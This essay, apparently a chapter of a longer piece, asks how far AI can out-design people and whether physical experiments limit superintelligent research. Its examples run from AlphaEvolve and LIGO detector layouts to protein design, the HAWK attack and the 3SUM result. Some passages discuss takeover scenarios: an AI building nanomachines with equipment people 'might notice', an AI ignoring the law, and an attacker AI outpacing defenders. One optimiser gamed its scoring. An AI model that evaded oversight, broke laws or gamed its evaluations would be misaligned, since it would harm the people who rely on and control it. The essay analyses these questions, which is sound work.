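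*Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lays out two layers of copper on an 8-millimetre-square board in seconds. Each layer is a grid of 64 by 64 squares. Even if every square could only be metal or bare, one layer would allow about 10¹²³³ patterns, and human engineers have tried hardly any of them. On average the designs came within 0.77 decibels of their targets, or about a fifth in signal power, but that figure is another neural network's prediction and nobody measured it on a finished board. Other systems choose the circuit as well as the metal shapes. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) describes one that does this for power amplifiers working at 30 to 120 gigahertz.

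Engineers can't read a pixelated part the way they read a textbook filter, so when the part fails, they don't know which square to change. *Can Language Models See the Circuit* tested whether a language model could translate the pattern of squares back into an ordinary circuit and use that circuit to make small repairs. According to the paper, this was the first known attempt.

The best-documented case of design by simulation is in gravitational-wave astronomy. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these ripples in space-time in 2015, bounces lasers along two four-kilometre arms and senses changes in length smaller than a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better layouts of its lasers and mirrors. Ten optical elements can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one by one,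 so the team simulated a grid of mirrors and beamsplitters that can act as almost any detector, depending on its settings. For example, setting a mirror to let all the light through effectively removes it from the layout. The computer could then search for designs by adjusting up to 463 settings a little at a time, which computers do well.

The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours and found more than 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. The team had first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each task, so any remaining gain had to come from the new layout. At their best, the new layouts were 2.2 to 5.3 times as sensitive, depending on the task. Averaged over the relevant frequencies, they were 1.6 times as sensitive to supernovae and 4.1 times as sensitive to the aftermath of neutron-star collisions. These are large gains for astronomers,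 because a detector that can sense a source four times as far away covers about 64 times the volume of space.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, and the simulation left out some effects, such as heat noise in the mirror coatings. When the team checked for that noise, it found "unacceptably high" levels in the simplified designs and had to run the optimisation again with longer light paths. The program also exploited the scoring by producing detectors with very narrow sensitivity peaks at exactly the frequencies measured, if the researchers measured too few. A stronger optimiser would presumably find more ways to score well without producing what people want, and so would need a better simulator.

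Rana Adhikari, one of the three, told Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first outputs were "not comprehensible by people". The team removed the parts that made no difference, then spent months working out why the rest helped. One design sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. The physicists eventually realised that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari thinks building LIGO this way would have made it 10 to 15% more sensitive all along. This is far below the best simulated gains, but it is impressive for a machine that thousands of people had thought about for 40 years. The AI had found a use for known physics that people had overlooked.

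Mario Krenn's group has also used this kind of search to design tabletop experiments. One was meant to entangle two photons that had never met, putting them in a single shared quantum state. Physicists had known a way to do this since 1993, but the software produced a simpler one that looked nothing like it. Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong", but a mathematical analysis showed that it was right. In December 2024, a team led from Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that the design worked.

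How hard a design is to understand depends partly on the software that produced it. Scientific American reports that Krenn and his colleagues needed days or weeks to understand what their first program, MELVIN, had done, but could read the output of a later one, THESEUS, almost at once. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) reports that a language model from a group led by Sören Arlt writes blueprints for whole families of experiments, some of them previously unknown. Such a blueprint is usually easier to learn from than a single layout, because people can see what stays the same as the experiment grows.

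### Designs already at work in Google's computers

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses the same evolutionary loop as Thompson, but with a language model proposing the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a paper from 2026, sets out the steps:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
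3. The evaluator runs each new version, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found this way had been recovering 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources for over a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up a vital piece of the code for Google's language model, Gemini, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small, real example of Good's feedback loop.

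In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised for Google's AI chips, the TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a later circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company put it straight into its next generation of TPUs. It also reports quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, and a better rule for managing fast memory, found in two days when people had previously needed months.

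Most of these designs are easier to explain than Thompson's circuit. The scheduling rule is short, readable code that engineers can debug. For the 2025 circuit, engineers could verify that the new version still worked, and they didn't need to know how anyone would have thought of it.

A few per cent is a large gain where good engineers have worked for years. AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics gives some idea of how often it beats people. Google DeepMind gave it more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

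The figures leave out the human work that comes first. AlphaEvolve took over much of the search, but people still had to work out what they wanted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an observational study of experts using the system for mathematics, describes how they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it gave them valid solutions.

### Proteins, which need a laboratory

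Computer scores are less trustworthy in biology. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier model built for proteins, OpenAI warned that such scores are "often of limited value" because they may not carry over to the real world. So to find out whether GPT-6, a general-purpose language model, could design proteins, OpenAI had a laboratory make and test the model's designs.

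OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports evidence that proteins designed with AI bound to all five target proteins. Many drugs work by binding to a protein. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound to their targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, but specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

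This doesn't beat the best earlier method. RFdiffusion, an AI built specifically for protein design, reached 19% in its original paper, although a fair comparison would need the same targets. On a computed test, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has confirmed that advantage in a laboratory. In another experiment, the model redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. That is an easier task, because the model starts from a protein that already works.

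An 11% success rate is useful for proteins because a laboratory can test hundreds of them in one round, but it would be useless for bridges, which can't be tested that way. The designs also come with a kind of explanation. For one target, the model proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote code to search for shapes and sequences that would support that contact. People can read this reasoning, but a protein may well stick to its target for some other reason.

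### Codes and theorems

The most striking results of 2026 are about abstract objects. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and cut the strength of HAWK's keys in half. Key strength is measured as an exponent, so if breaking a key used to take 2¹²⁸ steps, it now takes 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

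The attack uses a symmetry that nobody had noticed in HAWK's lattice, the regular grid of points on which its security rests. People can follow the attack and test it by running it. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key for a small challenge version of HAWK in 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server. The AI did most of the research, while people directed it and verified the results. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

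But nobody's messages became less safe, because no production system used HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a second attack, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The targeted version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds. Claude made an existing attack on a version cut to seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs an impractical amount of specially chosen data.

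Three months later an unreleased Anthropic model refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) explains that experts widely believed no method could bring the exponent below 2. They had no proof, but many people had tried and failed. Some 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster method for one would give a faster method for all. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Williams and Joshua Alman (2026), gives a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps.

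This is a major theorem with almost no practical effect. For a list of a million numbers, n² divided by n^1.9992 is about 1.011, a saving of around 1%, which the extra work in each step of a complicated method could easily outweigh. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A more extreme case came later in October, when AI refuted a famous hypothesis about 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only when the puzzle has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

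Other famous results change little because they confirm what people already assumed. In November an AI proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 about the limits of quantum computers. The proof rules out a class of speed-ups that most experts already doubted, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers. Mathematicians value such theorems because they settle questions. But a scheduling rule that frees 0.7% of Google's computers is much more useful to an engineer than the disproof of the 3SUM hypothesis, at least until someone lowers the exponent much further.

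It is also hard to say how much of the 3SUM result was the AI's own work. One of the two researchers who wrote it up had suggested the same approach years earlier, and a student had tried it without success and left unpublished notes. The researcher gave those notes and two published papers to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and each produced the key step in under half an hour. Without the notes, both failed in all three attempts. The unreleased model apparently managed without them. So people had come very close, and the public models lacked only one good idea about where to look.

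### How far beyond people, and with how much help?

An AI that adjusts a part someone else invented is much less alarming than one that invents new kinds of machine by itself. The cases therefore need sorting by how open-ended the AI's search was and how much help it had, as well as by how far its designs went beyond human work.

| Case | Gain over human work | What the search could change | Help from people and laboratories |
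|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | No direct comparison | Wiring of 100 cells | Task, scoring and a real chip |
| NASA's antenna | Better than the contractor's | Shape of one wire | Basic form, scoring and prototypes |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Up to 5.3 times as sensitive, in simulation | Layout and settings of known optical parts | Parts, simulator and months of interpretation |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.7% of Google's computing; 23% on one piece of code | Any code the evaluator can score | Starting program, evaluator and sometimes months of steering |
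| GPT-6.2's proteins | None shown | Shape of a small protein | Specialised models and a laboratory |
| Attack on HAWK | Key strength halved | Any mathematical attack | Direction and verification |
| 3SUM | Exponent from 2 to 1.9992 | Any algorithm | Decades of published work and an expert write-up |

The last two rows have the most open searches. Their results are arguments, so nothing has to be built, and success is clear-cut because it depends only on whether the proof is correct or the stolen key works. For physical objects, people had narrowed the search beforehand by choosing the parts, the goal and the simulator. The argument about superintelligence requires an open search, little help and a large gain in a physical technology, and none of these cases combines all three.

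Today's AI can beat excellent engineers and mathematicians where it gets fast and reliable feedback. It is much less dependable at ordinary professional work, where a client may want several things at once and no formula can score the result. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The strongest public models therefore still fall short of the professional on more than half of these projects.

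A superintelligence would by definition be far better than any of these systems, so their record doesn't show the limit of what it could design. Nor can we safely assume that the trend will continue. Even a perfect search through a fixed set of parts can only find their best arrangement, and a scheduler can't recover more computing than Google was wasting. To go much further, an AI would have to decide what to look for, think of new parts and build a simulator that can be trusted, as people did in most of these cases. General-purpose models have started on some of this, as GPT-6 did when it wrote its own code to search for protein shapes. But a simulator is only as good as the measurements behind it, and where nobody has made those measurements, a better designer would still have to get them.

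## How far can thinking replace experiments?

Most research includes tests in the physical world, which take time however fast the researcher thinks. These tests are the experimental bottleneck. A trial that follows patients for a year still takes at least a year, even if an AI designs it and analyses the results in seconds.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the bottleneck is real. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book, they compare it to a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback to and from the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. Computer engineers have a formula for cases like this, Amdahl's law:

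S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here S is how many times faster the whole job gets, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part gets. For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and k is 10, so S is 2.5. Even an infinitely fast car would only raise S to 3. Similarly, if a fifth of a research project's time is spent waiting for tests, an AI that did all the rest instantly would finish the project only five times as fast.

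Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison overstates the bottleneck, because a clever enough researcher can redesign the slow part too. The shopper could send a list ahead and spend 15 minutes checking the bags. If the part that seemed fixed gets m times faster, the formula becomes S = 1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k), and the speedup is no longer capped at 3.

| | Travel | Choosing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
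| Horse | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 1 |
| Car | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 72 minutes | 2.5 |
| Infinitely fast car | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 |
| Car, and a list sent ahead | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 27 minutes | 6.7 |

Both sides can accept this arithmetic. They disagree about m, or how much of the waiting an AI could get rid of.

### Ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list six things a very fast thinker could do instead of waiting:

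- Think harder about old observations, which may already contain the answer. Robots, for example, can now learn some skills purely in simulation.
- Find a test that is just as reliable but faster.
- Run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable one.
- Test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards.
- Build equipment that does the experiments faster.
- Take the ten likeliest answers and build something that works whichever is true.

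Their main example of old observations is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is a bending of space and time. In 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed the stars around the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun bent their light as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need the eclipse, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The orbit slowly turns, a little faster than Newton's theory can explain, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure. Scientists didn't count this as a successful prediction because the observations were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call that rule a crutch for people who are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat.

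They are right that the eclipse wasn't essential. But the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit is only about a hundredth of a degree a century, and astronomers could detect it only because they had been measuring the planet through telescopes for generations. Einstein could do without the eclipse because he had all those earlier observations to draw on. An AI would have far more data. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with new hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, and so design a more informative next experiment. Nobody knows how many good theories the existing data would support.

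Untangling mixed results can save a great deal of testing. Suppose one of 1,024 components is faulty, and each has a ten-digit binary number. Ten groups are tested at the same time. The first group contains every component whose first digit is 1, the second group every component whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each group that fails gives a 1 in the faulty component's number, and each group that passes gives a 0. One round of ten tests therefore replaces up to 1,023 tests in a row. This works only if there is exactly one fault and the test can detect it in a group of 512.

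Parallel tests have a similar limitation. A test that is right 70% of the time is poor evidence, but the majority of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent. If the tests share a flaw, they will give the same wrong answer. For example, mice are quicker and cheaper to test than people, but many drugs have worked well in mouse after mouse and then failed in patients.

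For the last item on the list, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites. The engineers programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so the system would work whether or not the theory was right. That is sensible when there is one open yes-or-no question, but with twenty independent ones, the design would have to work in more than a million cases.

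The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a human's DNA, is an example of people redesigning the slow part of research. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Better methods and machines let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years, and the project finished $300 million under budget, but it still took 13 years. The work was also relatively easy to speed up, because everyone knew what to measure and researchers could read different stretches of DNA at the same time.

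Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly because a failed attempt wastes almost nothing. Engineers can't do that with a probe, so they work extremely hard to get it right before launch, and they give it general-purpose instruments so that they can try new ideas from the ground. People clearly do substitute thinking for testing when tests are expensive. But probe designers also spend years testing parts in vacuum chambers and on vibrating tables, and they mostly use parts that have flown before, whereas an entirely new kind of machine has no such track record.

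### The apple and the webcam

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not [as] the dominant hypothesis". The story is set in a world where one person in a thousand could have been an Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, one bit a second, and the bits form a picture from a universe with different physics. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third, and from these the physicists work out a good deal of the senders' physics. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently.

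This rests on Yudkowsky's point that each bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. His ideal learner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that assigns a starting probability to every theory a computer program could express. A theory whose shortest program is L bits long starts with a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose, for illustration, that general relativity took 10,000 bits to write down. Then 10,000 perfectly informative bits could make up for its low starting probability. One uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains more than seven million bits.

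However, Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computing power and relevant data. As Yudkowsky himself says, a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A computational physicist who writes as titotal based a reply on this point in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023).

According to titotal, the video wouldn't even reveal Newton's law that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, which on its own would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. So the video shows two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction, which looks like evidence against Newton's law. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that something off screen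 was about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. Simpler explanations would be that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship, or that things just fall.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes the apple's acceleration by less than one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that shifts the apple by less than a nanometre, while a webcam pixel covers about a millimetre. More frames barely help, because after the first twenty the AI can already predict the twenty-first. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed a huge lead ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind, and titotal points out that nobody does that kind of experiment by accident.

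Near the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the sample pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that used neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. Any mind that confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

A commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same motion for everyday objects, so the motion favours neither, and that a mind fluent in the mathematics might find Einstein's more natural. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. The commenter replied that ease of computing is not the same as simplicity, and that Einstein's equation is quite short when written out. This is a fair point, and it is probably enough to defend what Yudkowsky literally wrote. An ideal mind going through all the simple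 theories would come across general relativity, but also a vast number of wrong theories that fit the apple just as well, and nobody can design a satellite without a way to pick the right theory from among millions. Even Yudkowsky's fictional physicists still had two rival theories after ten years with the first picture. They ruled out one when they saw the second picture and had to make a major change to the other after the third.

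A real AI would have read about general relativity, as titotal admits. The dispute matters for facts that nobody has written down yet. A better mind may be able to infer such a fact from existing data that are correlated with it, perhaps from measurements people made for another purpose. If no existing data are correlated with the fact, someone has to build an instrument to collect data that are.

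### What simulation can't calculate

Physicists already know the laws that govern nearly everything engineers build with, but working out what follows from those laws is hard. In principle, the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, gives the properties of almost any molecule or material. Its solution assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so one electron needs 1,000 numbers, two need a million, and N need 1,000ᴺ. The ten electrons of a water molecule need 10³⁰ numbers. The 28 electrons of one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, need 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

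Because this growth is exponential, adding computing power barely helps. A computer with a million times the memory could handle only two more electrons. Chemists have much more efficient methods than this grid, but no known method gives exact answers for every large molecule on an ordinary computer without the amount of computation growing in a similar way. Quantum computers might eventually avoid the problem in some cases.

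In practice, researchers use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the full list of arrangements with the overall density of electrons. The cost of the simple version grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and a more accurate method called GW grows roughly with the fourth power. If a 100-electron material takes a minute with the first and 100 minutes with the second, larger ones take this long:

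| Electrons | Simple approximation | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The extra time makes the results more accurate, but not exact. A material's band gap largely determines whether it is a semiconductor and what colour of light it gives off in an LED. The simple approximation often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. GW comes much closer, though in published tests its value for diamond was still off by about 8%.

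Simulation is still very useful for narrowing down which materials to test. A rough calculation discards nine-tenths of a few thousand candidates and a slower one discards most of the rest, so researchers only have to make a handful in the laboratory. A more capable AI would presumably find better approximations and might never need to make most of the materials people now make. Nobody, including titotal's colleagues in computational physics, knows how much better the approximations can get. But the few remaining candidates still need testing, because errors in the calculation partly determine which ones get selected. A material can look promising because the calculation got its band gap wrong in the desired direction.

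In chaotic systems, measurement limits prediction because small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. In real weather the gain would be smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Even a superintelligent AI could not work out the position of every gust of air from a few thousand weather stations.

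Engineers often make chaotic systems work without predicting their details. Nobody can predict the swirls in a water pipe, but water still reaches the tap because the pipe confines them. Experimental fusion reactors hold an unstable gas in place by measuring and correcting it many times a second. An AI that designs its own machines can choose designs whose unpredictable details don't matter, but it can't do this with things it didn't design, such as a patient's immune system.

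### How AI got past the protein problem

People used to cite protein folding as a calculation that even a superintelligence might not manage. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Critics of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario asked how an AI could predict the right one without a computer the size of a planet.

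In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It had learned regularities that let it skip nearly all the work of simulating the folding or searching through possible shapes. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) calls this kind of ability machine intuition. AlphaFold 2's success is a good reason to distrust any argument that AI can't solve a problem because the problem can't be simulated exactly. In nature, a protein folds in well under a minute, and evolution had kept the sort of proteins that fold reliably, so there were regularities to find.

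But AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. Many of those structures took a researcher months or years to determine. It also used databases of related proteins from different species, whose differences indicate which changes a protein can undergo and still work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs in science cluster in fields that already have good data, including structural biology. AlphaFold 2 could make many new experiments unnecessary only because past experiments had covered the same kind of molecule.

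Knowing a protein's shape also isn't enough to know what it does. OpenAI still had to test GPT-6's protein designs in a laboratory to find the roughly one in ten that bound to their targets.

### Getting it right at the first attempt

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario requires more than any of this, because nobody has the data for machines that don't exist yet. Some of his critics argue that even if such machines are possible, nobody could build them on the first try. They say an AI designing a new kind of molecular machinery would need measurements of those particular molecules, which it couldn't find on the internet. Trying 10,000 guesses in parallel wouldn't help, they argue, if none of them came close. Transistors are reliable today because engineers spent years experimenting to learn which designs and materials behave predictably.

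Defenders of the scenario answer that the AI only has to find one working design among an immense number of possibilities. It can avoid molecules that are hard to simulate and use stiff, simple ones. It can also build experiments into the plan, so that an early machine tests several options and continues with whichever succeeds.

The defenders are right that a designer can choose easy materials, but many things still have to go right together. If a machine has 100 new parts and each has a 99% chance of working as calculated, the whole machine works about 37% of the time. With 1,000 new parts, each would need a 99.93% chance for the machine to work half the time. Spare parts and tolerant designs help, unless all the calculations share the same error. The Nanofactory Collaboration's conflicting simulations of its diamond tool showed that this is a real danger. An AI that builds tests into its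 plan is a more believable inventor than one that needs none, but it is also slower, and it needs equipment that people might notice it using.

Hotz made a more general argument after his debate with Yudkowsky. Everyone accepts that a superintelligence couldn't crack AES encryption keys, he wrote, so people should also accept that many other searches will stay very hard for it, such as getting diamond nanobots right at the first attempt. Even for the shortest AES keys, which have 128 bits, a computer testing a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

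Inventing technology is less like guessing an encryption key than it may seem. Cryptographers designed AES so that a key with one wrong bit is as useless as a random one, so someone searching for the key can't tell when they are close. In most engineering, by contrast, a poor design can be improved step by step. A bad wing still produces some lift, and many different wings will fly. Chemistry also wasn't designed to be hard to work out, as AES was. But a self-copying machine that makes 99% of its own parts may be useless, so some inventions could be more like finding a key than improving a wing.

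Declaring a calculation out of reach is also risky, as events in 2026 showed. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel publicly challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field. He chose one that seemed to need too much computation, because nobody can tell how hard it is to have a new idea. The task was to calculate how particles scatter in a simplified theory that physicists use as a testing ground, to a precision called nine loops. Each extra loop makes the calculation much harder. Claude did it within about a month, as von Hippel (2026) describes in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*.

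The theory of Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, is consistent with both Hotz's pessimism and von Hippel's surprise. He argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run through every step. But every such system also has infinitely many "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and he thinks scientific progress consists largely of finding them. A smarter mind would find more, but there may be no shortcut to the answer an engineer needs, and often the only way to find that out is to search for a long time and fail.

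### Amodei's limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to say where more intelligence would help and where it wouldn't. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. He asks in the same way what runs short once intelligence is plentiful, and suggests five things:

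- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an AI that respects them has to wait.
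- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computers need energy to erase bits.

Amodei acknowledges that the fourth limit wouldn't hold back an AI that didn't care about the law. He expects some of the other limits to loosen over time. For instance, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or speed up the building of a bigger particle accelerator. He thinks the limits would greatly slow AI at first, but that it would increasingly find ways around them.

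He is optimistic about biology for this reason. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that far more talented researchers could make ten times as many. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s as part of the immune system of bacteria, but they took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He adds that a small number of researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.

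CRISPR does look like a case where thinking was the bottleneck, but it is an example chosen with hindsight. In the 1980s, biologists also knew about thousands of other oddities in bacteria, most of which led to nothing useful. A smarter scientist might have ranked CRISPR among the most promising, but would still have had to test many of them to be sure.

Some readers of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought Amodei had been too cautious. In the online discussion, one argued that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people, and that nanotechnology would remove the limit on their speed altogether. Another asked how anyone could be confident that there were no ways round most of these bottlenecks. Robots would help when manual work holds up an experiment, but they wouldn't make cells divide any faster. And an AI couldn't use nanotechnology to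 get past the experiments it needs to invent it.

### Ideas waiting for a test

Today's AI is far weaker than the systems Amodei describes, but some scientists already have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

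Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among the scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its work, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

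Hall notes that the researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may attract people who use AI a lot. The answers are also impressions rather than measurements, and a longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily better. If AI increases the number of ideas faster than it improves them, the backlog will grow, but little will be lost by leaving the extra ideas untested. A much better AI might shorten the list by identifying which ideas to drop. The survey is good evidence that the bottleneck has already moved for many scientists, but much weaker evidence about how far a superintelligence could shrink it.

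Other recent papers also expect testing to become the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI beats people at nearly every scientific task a computer can do, and concludes that the need for physical evidence, trust and choices about what to pursue would then limit progress. Mathematics mostly avoids these limits because all of the work, including the checking, can be done on a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore expects fields to speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can automate checking.

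Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude to model how much AI could raise research output in different fields. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the company estimates that if AI did everything except the physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics. It would rise only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. Amdahl's law alone would give 2.5 times for those fields, but Anthropic used an economic model with a fixed research budget, so the figures needn't match. With present AI, the model gives about 2 times for computing and 1.4 for chemistry. These figures are calculations rather than observed gains, and they leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials.

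To raise the ceiling, scientists have to speed up the physical work. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. More of them would let scientists run more projects at once, but experiments that build on one another would still have to happen in order. If a new material needs ten rounds of testing and each round takes a month, testing will take ten months even with a thousand extra laboratories, unless scientists can learn enough from each round to need fewer.

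## How quickly could a lead in design become a lead in the world?

If an AI's new material needs ten months of tests, everyone else has ten months to improve their own AI systems. How much that helps them depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the defenders' best system is always six months behind the attacker's. If AI doubles in ability every six months, the attacker's system is twice as good, and the defenders may make up for that with more computers and factories. If AI doubles in ability every two weeks, six months is 13 doublings, and the attacker's system is about 8,000 times as good. There is no agreed unit for AI ability, so researchers usually measure something narrower, such as the computing power a system needs to get a given result.

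### A jump or a climb

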